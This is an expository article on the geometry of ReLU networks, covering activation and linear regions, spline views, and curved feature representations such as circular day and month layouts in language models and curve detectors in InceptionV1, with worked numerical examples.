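# Linear Regions and Curved Features in ReLU Networks

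## ReLU layers, linear regions and splines

A ReLU network is a neural network whose neurons apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network's other operations are addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The space of possible inputs therefore splits into many flat-sided regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

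Researchers nevertheless find curved shapes inside trained networks. Some networks represent a quantity as distance from a centre, so the inputs with a given property fill a disc. Others arrange numbers around a circle or compute a cosine. Such a network can be described by its flat pieces or by its curves, and it takes some work to see how the two descriptions are related and which explains more. The flat pieces are easier to start with because they follow from the network's definition, without any experiment.

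### Neurons, layers and probes

A network takes in a list of numbers, for example the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. We can treat this list as a point v in a space with one dimension per number. A neuron multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, its bias b. This sum, w·v + b, is the neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies ReLU and outputs max(0, w·v + b). It is "on" when the preactivation is positive and "off" otherwise.

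A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same input. Their outputs, called the layer's activations, form a list of numbers, or a point in a new space, which is the input to the next layer. An affine map multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector. A ReLU layer applies an affine map and then applies ReLU to each coordinate of the result. Without ReLU, any number of layers would reduce to a single affine map. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers. The last layer usually omits ReLU, and in a classifier it produces one score per class, with the highest score determining the predicted class.

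To find out what information a hidden layer contains, researchers often train a linear probe, a separate classifier that predicts a chosen property from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and found that classes become steadily easier to separate this way in deeper layers of a trained classifier. With language models, the usual practice, according to *LPASS* (2025), is to put a probe after every layer and have it predict something simple, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. A probe that chooses between two answers has one flat boundary in activation space, so it cannot separate the inside of a disc from the outside.

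### From hyperplanes to polytopes

A neuron switches between off and on where w·v + b = 0. This equation describes a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. As *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) explains, the hyperplane is perpendicular to the weight vector w, and the bias b sets how far it lies from the origin. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane, and on the other side its output grows in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane.

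Each neuron in a layer contributes one hyperplane, and together the hyperplanes divide the layer's input space into pieces. Each piece is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents that may extend to infinity in some directions. Crossing from one piece to the next switches one neuron on or off. The activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on, and the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region.

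Once the pattern is known, ReLU stops being a complication. For a neuron that is on, it does nothing; for one that is off, it multiplies by zero. So ReLU acts like a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, which Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a selection matrix. A network with one hidden layer computes

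f(v) = W₂ D₁ (W₁v + b₁) + b₂

and one with two hidden layers computes

f(v) = W₃ D₂ (W₂ D₁ (W₁v + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The weights W and biases b are fixed after training, so only the matrices D depend on the input, and they are constant throughout an activation region. Multiplying everything out therefore gives one matrix times v plus one vector, which is the same affine map for every input in the region.

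### A network with three hidden neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and three hidden neurons:

- A outputs max(0, x)
- B outputs max(0, y)
- C outputs max(0, x + y − 1)

Let the network's output be A + B − 2C. The rows of W₁ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the hidden biases are 0, 0 and −1, and the output weights are (1, 1, −2). The neurons' boundaries are the coordinate axes and the line x + y = 1.

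Three neurons allow eight combinations of on and off, but only seven occur. C can never be the only neuron on, because x and y would both have to be zero or less while adding up to more than 1. The classical formula for hyperplane arrangements also gives seven regions for three lines in general position (1 + 3 + 3).

| A | B | C | Where the pattern occurs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 0 |
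| on | off | off | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x |
| off | on | off | x ≤ 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | y |
| on | on | off | x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x + y |
| on | off | on | y ≤ 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − 2y |
| off | on | on | x ≤ 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − 2x − y |
| on | on | on | x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − y |

The region in the fourth row is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). D₁ has diagonal 1, 1, 0 there, so only the rows of A and B contribute to the slopes, which are (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). The constant is 0, so the output is x + y. Across the slanted line, in the region of the last row, C is also active. Its output weight is −2, so it adds −2·(1, 1) to the slopes and −2·(−1) = 2 to the constant. The slopes become (−1, −1) and the output is 2 − x − y.

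On the line x + y = 1 both formulas give 1. The output rises across the triangle to a ridge along its long side, then falls beyond it. The slope changes abruptly at the ridge, but the output never jumps at a boundary in any ReLU network, because a neuron that has just switched on still outputs almost nothing. The slope usually changes at a boundary, but it can stay the same if the rest of the network cancels the effect of the switch or doesn't pass it on to the output.

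### Why later boundaries bend

We now add a neuron E in a second hidden layer, with preactivation A + B − 2C − ½. Its boundary is a flat plane in the three-dimensional space of the first layer's activations. On the x–y plane of the inputs, the boundary lies wherever the last column of the table equals ½, and that column has a different formula in each region.

Where only A is on, E's boundary is the vertical line x = ½. It meets B's boundary at (½, 0), turns, and runs diagonally through the triangle as x + y = ½. At (0, ½) it meets A's boundary and turns again, into the horizontal line y = ½. A second strand, on the far side of the ridge, is made of segments of x + 2y = 3/2, x + y = 3/2 and 2x + y = 3/2. E is on between the two strands. A single neuron in the second layer can therefore mark out a bent band, which no neuron in the first layer can do. Its boundary splits six of the seven regions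 in two, so the network now has thirteen.

To see why the boundary bends, suppose E gives weight c to an earlier neuron with weights w and bias b. When that neuron switches on, E's preactivation gains the term c(w·v + b). This term is zero on the earlier neuron's boundary, so the two segments of E's boundary meet there without a gap. But the slope of E's preactivation changes by cw, and E's boundary is always perpendicular to that slope, so it generally turns. At (½, 0) the slope goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), so the boundary turns by 45 degrees.

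This is also the only way a bend can arise. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that, except for a negligible set of weights, a later neuron's boundary coincides with a single hyperplane inside each activation region of the layers before it. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) concludes that a later layer may therefore divide each earlier region differently. The standard name for such a boundary is "bent hyperplane", though it can be quite unlike a hyperplane. It can consist of separate pieces, as E's does, and it can close on itself. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, show a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second, where the second-layer neuron's boundary is a closed ring of six straight segments, a crude approximation to a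 circle.

In the quadrant where A, B and C are all off, E's preactivation is −½ everywhere, so no boundary passes through. If E's bias were zero, the preactivation would be zero throughout the quadrant, and the "boundary" would be a whole region instead of a line. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) points out such degenerate cases, and theorems in the area usually exclude them by assumption. Gaines and Bi's assumptions, for example, fail only on a set of weights with measure zero.

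Decision boundaries in real classifiers bend a great deal. Balestriero and colleagues describe a five-layer image network that distinguishes Egyptian cats from tabby cats, with 4,096 input dimensions. The decision boundary, where the scores for the two breeds are equal, is a single flat hyperplane in the space of the last hidden layer. Mapped back through the four earlier layers to the input space, it has so many folds that it looks like a jagged curve on a two-dimensional slice.

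### The spline account

A spline is a function made of polynomial pieces that fit together where they meet. *SplineCam* (2023) uses a general definition in which pieces of degree D must join with continuous derivatives up to order D − 1. When D = 1, the function only has to be continuous. Such a function is called an affine spline, and a ReLU network is an example.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, made this more specific. A max-affine spline takes the largest of several affine functions at each point:

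s(v) = max over r of (a_r·v + b_r).

A ReLU neuron computes max(0, w·v + b), the maximum of two affine functions, one of which is constantly zero. Max-pooling, common in image networks, keeps the largest activation in a small patch, so it is the maximum of as many functions as the patch has entries. Each output of a layer of such units is a max-affine spline, and the whole network is a composition of these layers.

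Fitting an ordinary spline requires choosing both the slopes and the boundaries between pieces, and in many dimensions the boundaries are infeasible to optimise directly. In a max-affine spline, the slopes and offsets determine the boundaries, because each affine function applies wherever it is the largest. Training adjusts only the weights and biases, and the boundaries move with them.

Balestriero and Baraniuk note that a whole network need not be a max-affine spline, even though each layer is. A maximum of affine functions is always convex, which means that its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The three-neuron network is not convex, since it outputs 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but 1 at the midpoint. The weight −2 on C causes this. If all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, the composition stays convex and the network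 is a single maximum of affine functions. With negative weights, it is generally just an affine spline.

Many language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU rather than ReLU. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, treat ReLU as a hard choice between the functions 0 and u. They show that weighting each function by a probability instead gives u times the sigmoid of u, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU has the same form, with the standard normal cumulative distribution function in place of the sigmoid. With these smooth activations, the sharp boundaries between regions become gradual transitions, and the affine map on each side holds only approximately.

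### Activation regions and linear regions

The literature often uses "linear region" for two different things, which Hanin and Rolnick distinguish most clearly. An activation region is the set of inputs with one activation pattern. Linear regions are the connected pieces of input space that remain after removing every point where the slope of the network's output jumps. Each linear region is therefore a largest connected set on which the network is one affine map, regardless of which hidden neurons are active.

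Activation regions and linear regions usually coincide, as they do in all seven rows of the table above, where no two outputs are the same. Hanin and Rolnick show that for typical weights most activation regions have their own slopes. But several activation regions can merge into one linear region, and both ways this can happen occur in a small network from Fu (2025), *Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks*. Its first layer computes max(0, y), max(0, −y) and max(0, x − y). The second layer has one neuron, which combines these with weights 1, −1 and 1, and the output is max(0, x, y).

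Ignoring points exactly on a boundary, Fu's network has five activation patterns, but its output, max(0, x, y), has only three flat pieces because two of the boundaries between patterns don't change the output's gradient. One is the positive half of the x-axis, where max(0, y) and max(0, −y) swap states. Their weights are 1 and −1, so together they contribute y on both sides. The other boundary is in the region where x and y are both negative. The first layer has two activation patterns there, but the second-layer neuron is off, so the output is zero for both.

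Activation regions are always convex. Once the states of the earlier neurons are fixed, every preactivation is an affine function of the input, so each activation region is the solution set of a list of linear inequalities. Linear regions, however, can be non-convex. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) describe a network with six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). The output is −y on a wedge of 225 degrees, and a straight line segment between two points near the wedge's edges can leave the wedge.

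Stargalla and colleagues collected six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" from earlier papers, which give counts of 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 on this same network. The count of 7 includes activation patterns that occur only along a line or at a point; *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) leaves such patterns out, which here would give 5. Confusing these definitions has caused small errors in published proofs and algorithms. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a linear region by its activation pattern but also mentions the alternative of merging neighbours with the same function. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) still ties each linear region to a unique pattern.

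Linear regions depend only on the function a network computes, while activation regions also depend on the weights it uses to compute that function. For example, two networks can compute max(0, x, y) with different hidden neurons and have different activation regions, even though both have the same three linear regions. Explaining a network by its activation regions therefore means explaining a particular implementation of the function, which may or may not be the goal.

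### Input space and hidden space

Linear regions can partition either the input space or a space of hidden activations. The thirteen regions of the example with neuron E lie in the plane of inputs, but we can also ask how later layers divide the space of first-layer activations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) defines activation patterns, called spline codes, for any run of consecutive layers. The codes for a run label polytopes in the input space of its first layer. One of the paper's figures shows a slice through the 40,768-dimensional space in front of a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, with boundaries from that layer and all the layers after it.

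The two kinds of partition look different and are used to answer different questions. In the hidden space of the example, E's boundary is the unbroken plane A + B − 2C = ½. Most of that plane is irrelevant because the network has only two inputs, so its activations cannot fill the three-dimensional space. The activations that occur form a folded sheet, parts of which have collapsed. The quadrant where all three neurons are off maps to a single point, and the region where only A is on maps to a half-line. E's two bent strands in the input plane are made up of the inputs whose activations lie where E's hidden-space plane cuts this sheet. A disc or circle found in a hidden layer is a shape in the hidden space, and the corresponding curve in the input space may look different.

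Points also differ in their distance from a neuron's boundary. In a layer's input space, an activation vector z lies |w·z + b| / ‖w‖ from the boundary. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, use this formula to study a few activations that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Under their assumptions, a large enough coordinate in z moves the point away from every boundary in the layer. They set the four largest activations to zero in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, and the number of boundaries crossing a small neighbourhood of a data point, summed over layers, rose from about 12 to 43. Zeroing four random activations left it at about 12. Their derivation assumes ReLU, but the experiment suggests that the geometry is useful for transformers too.

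### Two kinds of polytope

"Polytope" has a second meaning in research on superposition, which is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Each feature has a direction in activation space, called a feature vector, and these vectors cannot all be at right angles because they outnumber the dimensions. A polytope in this sense is the shape with feature vectors at its corners. In the small trained networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the feature vectors formed regular arrangements, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms. Five features at the corners of a pentagon share two dimensions, so each has two-fifths of a dimension.

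These polytopes have features at their corners. No neuron switches on or off at their sides, and the points inside them need not share an affine map. An activation region is also a polytope, but its sides are where neurons switch, one affine map holds throughout its inside, and its corners are only points where several boundaries meet. Black and colleagues use "polytope" to mean an activation region, but the two senses are easy to confuse because the paper that proposes their polytope lens, a method of grouping activation regions by meaning, also discusses superposition.

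## Three things meant by a curved feature

Researchers use "curved" as loosely as "polytope". Sometimes it describes the layout of a feature, meaning that the activations move along a curve as the feature's value changes. For example, a language model may arrange the days of the week on a circle. Sometimes it describes a boundary, meaning that a curved line or surface separates the activations with some property from the rest, like the boundary between a disc and a ring around it. And sometimes it describes a function, meaning that a number the network computes follows a curve, such as a cosine, as another quantity varies.

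### Layout, boundary and function

Suppose a layer places the seven days of the week at equal steps around the unit circle, with day k at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). The layout is curved, but a straight line separates Saturday and Sunday from the other five days, so a linear probe can classify weekends and weekdays without error. A circular boundary would do no better, because a different circle crosses the unit circle in at most two points, and the straight line through those points divides the days the same way. Some groupings, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday against the rest, cannot be separated by either a line or a circle.

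A feature can have a curved boundary without a curved layout. Suppose the activations fill a square and the feature is present within distance 1 of the square's centre. The activations cover an area rather than lying along a curve, but the feature's boundary is a circle, so no linear probe can reproduce it. One trained text classifier stores its country feature roughly this way.

A function can be curved without a curved set of activations or a curved boundary. Suppose the activations fill the strip where x runs from 0 to π, and the next layer outputs cos x, the kind of function that small networks trained on modular arithmetic compute. The output curves as x changes, but the activations fill an area, and the straight line x = π/3 separates the points where cos x is above ½ from those where it is below.

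Whether a function counts as curved also depends on the variable. The cosine of an angle is a curved function of the angle, but it is also the first coordinate of a point on the unit circle, so a linear probe can recover it exactly from the point's coordinates. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a general version. If a layer represents a number z by a point whose coordinates include z, z² and so on up to the p-th power, then a weighted sum of the coordinates can produce any polynomial in z up to degree p. Because the points lie on a curve, a linear function of the coordinates is enough where a curved function of z would otherwise be needed. They suggest this as a reason for a model to represent a single number in more dimensions than it seems to need.

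A ReLU network can only approximate a curved function or boundary, because the functions and boundaries it computes are made of flat pieces. But it can place separate points exactly on a curve, such as seven points on a circle for the days of the week.

### Days and months in language models

The best-known circular layouts come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They wanted features that need two or more dimensions, not pairs of simpler features plotted together. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Their examples are latitude and longitude for the first case, and dog breeds that each have their own dimension for the second. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point leaves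 at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are far from independent, and because both are usually non-zero, so they do occur together.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Training penalizes the autoencoder for each dictionary vector it uses, so it tends to represent a circle with many similar vectors, each covering a short stretch. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting points. They searched every layer of GPT-2 and three layers of Mistral 7B, an open language model. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Mistral had circles for days and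 months. When they scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 for irreducibility, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

These look like circles only when projected onto certain planes. Engels and colleagues plotted whichever pair of principal components (the directions in which the points vary most) showed the circle best, usually the second and third. The first component mostly tracks how strongly the feature is present, so they think the full shape is closer to a cone. Modell and colleagues rescaled Mistral's day and month activations to equal length and plotted them in three dimensions, where the loops weave up and down. The points are still in order around the loop, but the radius is not constant.

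A model can have these circular layouts without being able to do the arithmetic that seems to go with them. Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering 49 combinations for weekdays and 144 for months. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 29 and 143 correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10.

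To intervene on the two larger models, they took the activation at the word naming the day, reduced it to its top five principal components, and trained a linear probe to map these onto a unit circle. They then moved the point to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word. It usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last word of the prompt.

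They repeated the experiment in Mistral using the plane the autoencoder had found. At layer 8, the average difference between the scores for the old and new answers was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted probe (lower means a stronger push towards the new answer). But when they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted probe gave about zero. The plane that transferred better was found without using any information about weekdays, which is some evidence for the circle.

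### Multi-dimensional and non-linear features

The linear representation hypothesis claims that each feature in a language model is a single direction, present to a greater or lesser degree, and that an activation vector is a sum of a few such features. Engels and colleagues reject only the first claim. The days of the week lie in a two-dimensional plane within the activation space, and the model adds the day's position in that plane to the contributions of other features. A linear probe with two outputs recovers the position. In this sense the feature is linear but multi-dimensional, and Engels and colleagues explain in a footnote that they dispute only the "one-dimensionally" in their title. They credit the distinction to a discussion prompted by an earlier draft.

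Their test for irreducibility depends only on the layout, so it can miss a curved boundary. For example, a feature might be present only near the centre of a round Gaussian cloud. The two coordinates are independent, so the cloud counts as two separate one-dimensional features under their definition. But no linear probe can detect the feature, because it depends on both coordinates together.

### Why circles form, and what models do with them

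A circle can arise from the statistics of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Suppose that how often two months occur near each other depends only on the time between them. Then each row of the table of co-occurrences is the previous row shifted by one place, and any such table can be broken down into sines and cosines. The largest pair of these components puts the months on a circle. Years don't repeat in a cycle as months do, and the theory predicts an open curve with ripples for them.

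The predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence containing two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries and used it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

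If text statistics alone can produce a circle, the circle may have little to do with how a model calculates. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle of months. When they copied the relevant part of layer 18's activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. At the last word of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the circle of months did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25.

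Llama represents the sum as positions on circles that differ from the day and month circles. They have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and a set of 28 neurons in layer 18 computes the positions. This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, because moving the input month along its circle changes the number that goes into the sum. But it weakens their suggestion that the day and month circles are the basic unit of the computation.

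Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, then tried to improve the same model by making its number circles more regular. On 1,074 month questions, some with offsets of several years, the model was right 36.3% of the time. They fine-tuned it with a loss that only pulled the representations of the month and the offset towards ideal positions on the circles, without scoring its answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. But when they copied the fine-tuned model's circle coordinates into the original model, accuracy reached only 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, so the training must have changed something important outside the circles it targeted.

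### A curve that counts characters

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a curved layout whose use is better understood. To predict the next line break in text with a fixed line width, a model has to count the characters already in the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. In the first three dimensions, the curve looks like a helix. It is a feature manifold, meaning a curve or surface on which each point represents a value of the feature.

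A linear probe predicts the count from these activations with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so a linear probe's success is not evidence that the values lie on a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single dimension would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough and that 150 perpendicular dimensions would be wasteful, so the model represents the count on a rippled curve in a few dimensions. To check that the model uses the curve, they replaced the count's position in the six-dimensional subspace with the average position for a different count, which changed where the model broke the line.

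The next steps turn the curved layout into a linear decision about whether the next word fits on the line. Some attention heads, the parts of a language model that compare and move information between words, rotate the curve for the current character count relative to a similar curve for the line width. The two curves line up when the remaining space falls within a certain range, and several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. With one quantity on each axis, a straight line can separate words that fit from words that are too long, and Gurnee and colleagues found that a linear boundary does separate them.

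They also rebuilt the curve from ten learned dictionary features, two or three of which are active at most counts. The rebuilt curve follows the 150 averages closely but has slight kinks near the features' directions. They compare this to a spline approximating a smooth curve. The same shape can therefore be described as smooth or piecewise, but these pieces come from a learned dictionary and aren't the model's linear regions.

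Todd and colleagues found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. Training only its shape cut the average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while training on the line breaks themselves cut it to 4.6.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

"Curve" can also refer to a shape in the input. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in layer 3b of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved contours. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and its response falls off in a bell shape as the contour rotates away from it. The neuron they examined most closely, 3b:379, is on in about 11% of cases. Its preactivation can be near zero for contours about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, and beyond that it is usually off.

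The individual neuron involves no curved geometry, since its boundary in the previous layer's activation space is flat. The circle appears when we consider the ten neurons together. As an idealisation, represent an orientation θ by the point p = (cos θ, sin θ), and let neuron i have the preferred orientation θᵢ, with uᵢ the unit vector in that direction. It outputs

max(0, uᵢ·p − c) = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ) − c).

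In this plane the neuron is a half-plane detector, a ReLU neuron whose boundary is a line. The line cuts an arc off the circle, and the neuron responds only to orientations in that arc. If c = cos 45°, or about 0.71, the arc covers 90 degrees. With ten such neurons spaced 36 degrees apart, two or three are active at any orientation, and their relative strengths specify the orientation. As the contour makes a full turn, the ten outputs trace a closed loop in ten-dimensional space. The family therefore has a curved layout, even though each neuron has a flat boundary.

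The real neurons are less evenly spaced. Cammarata and colleagues found gaps in the orientations they cover. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same layer and found additional curve features in the gaps. One double curve neuron split mainly into two single-orientation features and a weaker feature that responded to both orientations. This weaker feature shrank when Gorton increased the penalty for using many features.

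*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces the autoencoder's single directions with small groups of directions, and concludes that all the curve detectors read from one continuous manifold. This manifold is more complicated than the idealised flat circle because it also has higher Fourier modes, which are components that oscillate more than once per full turn.

The detectors behave regularly enough that researchers can build them by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), neurons with hand-designed weights responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also describes curve detectors in vision transformers, using the same measurements of response against angle.

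### A slab, an XOR and a disc

A linear probe can fail to read a feature even when the feature isn't curved. Three shapes in a plane with coordinates x and y show why.

A slab is the set of points near zero on one axis, for example those with −1 < x < 1. No single line separates it from the rest of the plane, but its boundary is two parallel straight lines. Two ReLU neurons are enough to detect it, since max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1) is zero inside the slab and positive outside.

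In an XOR ("exclusive or") layout, the feature is present when exactly one of two conditions holds, for example when x and y have opposite signs. Its boundary is two straight lines that cross. A linear probe fails on both this layout and the disc x² + y² < 1, but only the disc has a curved boundary.

With a handful of clusters, the shapes can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a feature is present in clusters at (½, −½) and (−½, ½) and absent in clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The slab −1 < x + y < 1 classifies all four correctly, and so do the opposite-signs rule and the disc of radius 1. The descriptions only come apart at other points:

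| Point | Slab: −1 < x + y < 1 | XOR: opposite signs | Disc: distance below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | yes | yes | no |
| (0.3, 0.3) | yes | no | yes |
| (1.5, −0.2) | no | yes | no |

The disc fits because the two "yes" clusters are closer together than the two "no" clusters. If the "yes" clusters are moved out to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that the four clusters form a square, the slab and the XOR still fit but no disc does. More generally, when four clusters are at the corners of a parallelogram, with "yes" at the ends of one diagonal and "no" at the ends of the other, a disc fits only if the "yes" diagonal is shorter. This is because, from any centre, the squared distances to the two ends of a diagonal add up to twice the squared distance to its midpoint plus half the squared length of the diagonal. The diagonals share a midpoint, so if both "yes" clusters are nearer the centre than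 both "no" clusters, the "yes" diagonal must be shorter. Whenever it is shorter, a disc centred on the midpoint works.

The corners of the square lie on a circle, so this feature has a circular layout, but no disc can read it. Calling a feature a disc therefore requires activations from elsewhere in the plane as well as the four clusters.

The circle of weekdays has the same weakness, because seven clusters fit a heptagon as well as a circle. Engels and colleagues looked for points between the clusters by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The "very early" activations fell on the Sunday side of Monday, and the "very late" ones fell on the Tuesday side. They also set activations directly to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle, which ordinary prompts had not produced, and concluded from Mistral's answers that it encodes the day in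 the angle.

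## How straight boundaries add up to a disc

Each neuron in a ReLU layer has a straight boundary, but the layer can approximately separate the inside of a circle from the outside by adding up the outputs of neurons whose weight vectors point in different directions. The simplest case has one axis and two neurons.

### Two neurons on one axis

A single ReLU neuron responds on only one side of its boundary. A second neuron facing the opposite way covers the other side, and the two outputs add up to an absolute value:

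max(0, t) + max(0, −t) = |t|.

The neurons max(0, t) and max(0, −t) output 3 and 0 at t = 3, and 0 and 3 at t = −3. Their sum is |t|, the distance from zero, and a threshold on that distance picks out a slab. The threshold can be another neuron, such as max(0, 1 − |t|), which is active only for −1 < t < 1, or the comparison of class scores at the end of the network. Both neurons in the pair switch on or off at t = 0, the centre of the slab, so the same pair works for a slab of any width.

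The absolute value also folds the axis at zero, so t and −t get the same value. A later layer that receives only |t| therefore gives the same output for both.

In a plane, we can use one pair of neurons per axis to compute |x| and |y|. Their sum equals 1 along a square standing on its corner. The corners are at distance 1 from the centre and the middles of the sides are at distance 0.707, so the square is a poor approximation of a disc. Adding pairs for more directions makes the shape rounder.

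### Half-plane detectors facing every way

Take n half-plane detectors whose boundaries all pass through the centre of the plane, with unit weight vectors u₁, …, uₙ at equal angles. For a point v at distance r from the centre and at angle θ, the detector facing θᵢ outputs r·max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ)). Let S(v) be the average of the n outputs. As n grows, the average approaches an integral over all directions:

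S(v) → (r/2π) ∫ max(0, cos φ) dφ = (r/2π) · 2 = r/π.

Only the half-turn where the cosine is positive contributes to the integral, and it contributes 2 whatever the angle θ. With enough detectors, the average therefore measures distance from the centre, and the rule S < c picks out a disc of radius πc.

With finitely many detectors the contours of S are polygons. Suppose n is even and at least 4. The detectors then form opposite pairs, and the two members of a pair share a boundary, so there are n/2 lines through the centre. They cut the plane into n equal wedges, and half of the detectors are on in each wedge. The weight vectors of those n/2 detectors add up to a vector that points along the middle of the wedge and has length 1/sin(π/n). Dividing by n gives

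S(v) = r cos α / (n sin(π/n)),

where α is the angle between v and the middle of the wedge. Since r cos α is just the distance travelled along the middle line, each contour crosses the wedge as a straight segment at right angles to that line. The segments from neighbouring wedges meet at the boundary between them and form a regular polygon with n sides. Its nearest points to the centre are the middles of the sides, its farthest are the corners, and the ratio of these two distances is cos(π/n).

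| Detectors | Wedges and sides | Inner radius ÷ outer radius | Largest error against the best-fitting circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.707 | 17% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.924 | 4.0% |
| 16 | 16 | 0.981 | 1.0% |
| 32 | 32 | 0.995 | 0.24% |

Sixteen detectors thus cut the plane into 16 wedges, one for each side of the polygon. Each wedge is an activation region with its own affine map, so the network's function has no curvature within a wedge.

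An odd number of evenly spaced detectors approximates a disc better, because no two share a boundary line. Seven detectors have seven boundary lines and give a polygon with 14 sides, while eight give an octagon.

All the output weights here are positive, so S is convex and is a single max-affine spline, with one affine function per wedge. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) states more generally that a sum of ReLU neurons without biases equals the largest value of z·v over points z in a zonotope, a polytope built by adding line segments together. Each corner of the zonotope is the slope of the sum in one region. In d dimensions, n neurons give at most 2[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] corners, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the plane this is 2n, which odd arrangements reach. In three dimensions, 16 neurons can have up to 242.

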